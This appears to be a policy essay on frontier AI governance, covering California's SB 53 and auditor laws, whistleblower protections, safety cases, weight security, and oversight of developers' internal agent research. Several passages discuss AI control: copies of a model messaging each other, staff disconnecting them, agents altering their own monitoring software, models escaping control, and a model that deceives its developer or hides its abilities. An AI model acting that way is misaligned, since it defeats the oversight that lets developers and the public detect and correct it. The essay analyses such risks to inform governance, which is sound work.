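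In September 2026, California passed two laws about AI auditors. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency, CIO Dive reports. According to LegiList's summary of the bill before it passed, it would restrict auditors from auditing companies that had employed them in the previous 12 months. SB 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organizations".

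Developers don't have to hire an auditor. The final text, printed in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets those that do pay market rates as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. It doesn't include the independent selection of auditors or the repeat measurements used in Gujarat.

If a model harms someone and the victim sues, an audit counts as relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early draft of the bill favored developers more. If an approved body had certified a model, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim could show otherwise. Legislators were right to drop this presumption, because it would have given developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

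### Securing the weights

Experts can write detailed rules for protecting model weights. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the company's legal duties in California and the EU, lists encryption, approval by more than one person and detailed logs. But the public can't inspect the logs, and publishing them might help someone steal the weights.

Employees can see whether the protections exist, and so can an investigator who obtains the records later. A regulator can therefore require the company to keep records it can't secretly alter, and can protect employees who report that the records are false.

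SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is violating the act or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, they can report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to investigate. If an employee is punished and shows that the report probably contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have punished the employee anyway. A large developer must also offer an anonymous internal channel, update the person who used it every month, and share the reports with its directors every quarter.

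An invented example shows why protection is worth having even if most people stay silent. Suppose 20 employees know that a server holding the weights is unprotected, and each has a 5 percent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

If legal protection raises each person's chance to 10 percent, the combined chance rises to about 88 percent. In practice the employees would talk to each other and fear the same managers, so both figures are probably too high.

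The result also depends on how many of the people who know about a problem are protected. According to a California Legislature analysis, late amendments to SB 53 removed protection for contractors, although a contractor may well be the person who set up the server. An engineer outside the safety staff is still covered by California's general whistleblower law, but that law mainly applies to reports of illegal conduct and may not help someone who reports a danger that breaks no law.

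### Rules, standards and guiding principles

Lawmakers can't write a detailed rule for a danger nobody has thought of, but they can use a standard. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguished the two by when someone decides what the law requires. A ban on driving faster than 55 miles per hour is a rule, because legislators set the limit in advance. A ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard, because a court decides afterwards whether a driver was going too fast.

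Rules usually cost more to write, and standards cost more to apply. Let W be the extra cost of writing a rule and A the extra cost of applying a standard to one case. Over n similar cases, the rule is cheaper if

nA > W.

If a good rule costs $2 million more to write than a standard, but each case costs $200,000 more to argue under the standard, the rule pays for itself after ten cases. Every new frontier model needs a safety report, so a rule about reports would soon do so. A new kind of danger might come up only once, and a standard would then cost less.

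A standard can leave open what a developer should have done until after somebody has been harmed. It is safer to require the developer to give its reasons before it acts, and to have somebody review them in time to prevent harm.

The lawyer David Frydlinger and the economist Oliver Hart have proposed a similar approach for contracts. The parties write principles such as loyalty, honesty and fairness into the contract and agree to use them to settle unexpected questions. Under the principle of loyalty, each side is expected to give the other's interests the same weight as its own. A health authority on Vancouver Island and its hospital doctors adopted such a contract after a period of strained relations.

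A contract to act in someone's interests is still vague, but less so than "we will develop AI responsibly", because it says whose interests count and either side can complain to the other or refuse to renew. The public can't make such a contract with a developer, but an outside evaluator can. For example, they could agree that the developer will volunteer any information it would want in the evaluator's place. The evaluator can't get the same result by listing the documents it wants, because it doesn't know which ones to ask for.

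### Judging a new kind of risk

A safety case is a more disciplined way to give reasons. Feakins, Habli and Morgan define safety cases in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used them long before AI developers did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy.

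An inspector with a checklist has to find something the company missed. With a safety case, the company has to persuade the inspector.

Suppose a developer discovers that copies of its model, working for rival businesses, have started sending each other messages, and no policy has a threshold for this. The developer might argue that it can let them continue because its staff would notice a harmful plan and could disconnect the copies within an hour. As evidence, it could offer records of disconnection drills and trials in which a team planted suspicious messages. A reviewer might accept all of this and still object that the copies could do a great deal of damage in an hour. The developer would then have to change its plan or find a better argument.

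A developer should also say in advance what would change its judgment that a model's risks are acceptable. OpenAI promises to document its reasons for this judgment, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification "may no longer hold". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that developers can use to show they comply with the AI Act, includes this commitment too. Signatories send their justification to the EU AI Office, so officials can later find out whether one of those conditions arose and the developer carried on anyway.

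A safety case can also give false comfort. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer had recently prepared a safety case for it. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. The manufacturer had left about 40 percent of the hazards unresolved. A developer's safety case therefore needs a reviewer who expects to find something wrong, and the developer shouldn't be the only one choosing that reviewer.

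California's law is weaker on unfamiliar dangers. Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. An accidental blackout caused by many copies of a model would probably not qualify, because each copy would be doing what its owner asked. OpenAI's framework also covers harmful manipulation, one of the risks named in the EU code, but it sets no capability levels and calls the approach "exploratory".

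### Using models in the developer's own research

Suppose a developer wants thousands of AI agents to run experiments for its next model. Nobody can list the safe experiments in advance, because some are meant to test things nobody has tried. Outsiders can't see the experiments, and the developer's staff may not be able to read the records as fast as the agents produce them.

SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are confidential, and the act doesn't give the office power to forbid an experiment. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports. Under RAISE, developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with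 15 days in California for incidents that pose no imminent danger. Neither law requires developers to get permission for internal research.

The companies' own policies do not fill this gap. OpenAI's legal framework covers internal use only "in some cases". Fortune (2026) reported in July that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misaligned models for large-scale internal use. Outsiders could not settle that question by reading the company's policies.

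One remedy is to require the developer to win approval from a regulator, or from an embedded evaluator with the power to refuse, before it gives its agents more freedom. This only makes sense for a few important decisions, because an official who had to approve every experiment would either stop the research or start approving requests without reading them.

Another is to proceed in steps that the developer can reverse. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a research system has a hidden fault, which would cause $1 billion of damage at full scale. A trial at a hundredth of the scale would limit the damage to $10 million and reveal the fault four times out of five. Going straight to full scale has an expected loss of $50 million. Starting with the trial reduces it to

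0.05 × ($10 million + 0.2 × $1 billion) = $10.5 million.

OpenAI did something like this in August 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained and tested models at a smaller scale to gather "more evidence of alignment". OpenAI also paused many other workloads until it could move them to more secure systems. These were real sacrifices, but OpenAI decided for itself how much evidence was enough.

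A small trial may also miss a fault that appears only at full scale. The attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents, so a test with ten might have looked safe.

If nobody competent can approve a step and nobody could reverse it, the remaining option is to withhold the power to take it. The restriction can be narrow. For example, a law could let agents run experiments but forbid the developer from letting the agents change the software that monitors them.

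Better monitoring could make some of these decisions easier to check. That August, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen security throughout development. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes that the company had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, told him that the cost of compliance could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals, but that the safeguards might also be necessary. If the new requirements kept SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, they would not apply to most start-ups.

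### Does a binding policy become a vaguer one?

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and they can be fined up to $1 million for a violation. But a framework that promises "an appropriate review" instead of "a two-week review before every release" is hard to violate, because almost any review could be called appropriate.

Suppose a developer releases ten models a year and skips the promised review for one of them. If the promise is worded precisely, the developer risks a fine of up to $1 million a year. If it is worded vaguely, the developer probably risks nothing. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, especially after legislators cut the maximum from $10 million, but its lawyers can remove even that risk by deleting the few words that make the promise precise.

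OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 shows how unclear wording can help a company. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity, which OpenAI wrote in its report on the model meant "activating the associated safeguards". The Midas Project accused OpenAI of leaving out the safeguards against a model that deceives its developer or hides its abilities. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, OpenAI denied breaking the law but called its own framework's wording "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this.

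Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating. Whoever is right, OpenAI could defend itself by interpreting its own sentence after the event, which would have been much harder if the sentence had been clear.

But SB 53 can't have caused this ambiguity. OpenAI published the framework in April 2025, five months before the governor signed the law.

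Companies' later decisions to separate their legal frameworks from their voluntary policies are more suggestive. Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a "voluntary safety policy". OpenAI (2026) also published a separate legal framework in May 2026 and kept its older Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. The Preparedness Framework, which is at the centre of the Codex dispute, is therefore not the one OpenAI now presents as its framework under SB 53. This separation lets a company aim higher than the law requires without risking a fine whenever it falls short. But people can no longer assume that the law makes a developer keep the promises in its best-known safety policy.

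OpenAI's legal framework tends to be most definite where the law is definite. The company will assess the framework at least every 12 months and publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. SB 53 has very similar requirements. Where the law leaves more room, OpenAI "may" consult outside experts, adapts its safeguards "as appropriate" and relies on "holistic judgment" about whether a model has crossed a threshold. There are exceptions, such as the fairly definite protections for model weights. Nobody knows what OpenAI would have written without the law, so this pattern is only weak evidence that binding policies become vaguer.

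Some provisions of SB 53 discourage vagueness. A framework has to cover ten topics, including how the developer sets its danger thresholds and how it manages risks from internal use, so a company can't leave out an awkward subject. Developers also can't make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This also covers statements about their voluntary policies. But a company can satisfy both provisions by being honest and vague about all ten topics.

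The EU code is stricter. It specifies what signatories' frameworks must contain and requires them to send the AI Office an unredacted copy, so officials can question vague passages that the public never sees. Audits can also help with vague commitments. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to compare a company's conduct with regulations and industry best practice as well as with its own policy. A developer that promised only "appropriate" security would then fail the audit if its security was clearly worse than its competitors'.

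Two further changes would remove more of the incentive. The law could set a minimum for the most important safeguards, so that a company that missed one would pay the same fine however it had worded its policy. Courts could also choose the more cautious reading of an ambiguous safety promise, much as they often interpret an unclear insurance policy against the insurer that wrote it. OpenAI would then have had a reason to clarify its framework before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex.

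### What each position would accept

People who trust only checkable commitments would welcome the rule on publishing tests and the records of who had access to the weights. They could accept safety cases as proof that a developer had written down its reasons, but not as proof that its judgment was good. They would want the developer to hold off on internal research until an evaluator could see what its agents were doing.

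Those who think a general assurance can be enough would put more weight on the safety case and the guiding principles, because these show how a developer thinks when no rule applies. They would object to requiring prior approval for every action, because developers could then never show how they use discretion. They would rather begin with small, reversible steps and give more freedom to developers that used their discretion well.

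People who rely on incentives and law would like the whistleblower provisions, especially the heavy burden of proof on the employer. They would reject a $1 million maximum fine as far too small, and they wouldn't want developers to choose and pay their own auditors. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) argues that when people can't form beliefs about an organisation's motives, and its interests may conflict with theirs, they should depend on guarantees that reduce the need for trust. Holders of the strict view could share this reasoning. Manzini, Keeling and their colleagues all worked at Google or Google DeepMind, so their recommendation applied to their own employer too.

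The three groups would disagree most about a developer with an excellent record that wanted to let its agents do research faster than anyone could supervise. A supporter of general assurances might allow a limited trial, while the other two groups would first want to know who outside the company could stop it. All three could accept a ban on letting the agents alter their own monitoring. An embedded evaluator could check whether the developer followed the ban, and a careful developer would lose little by doing so.
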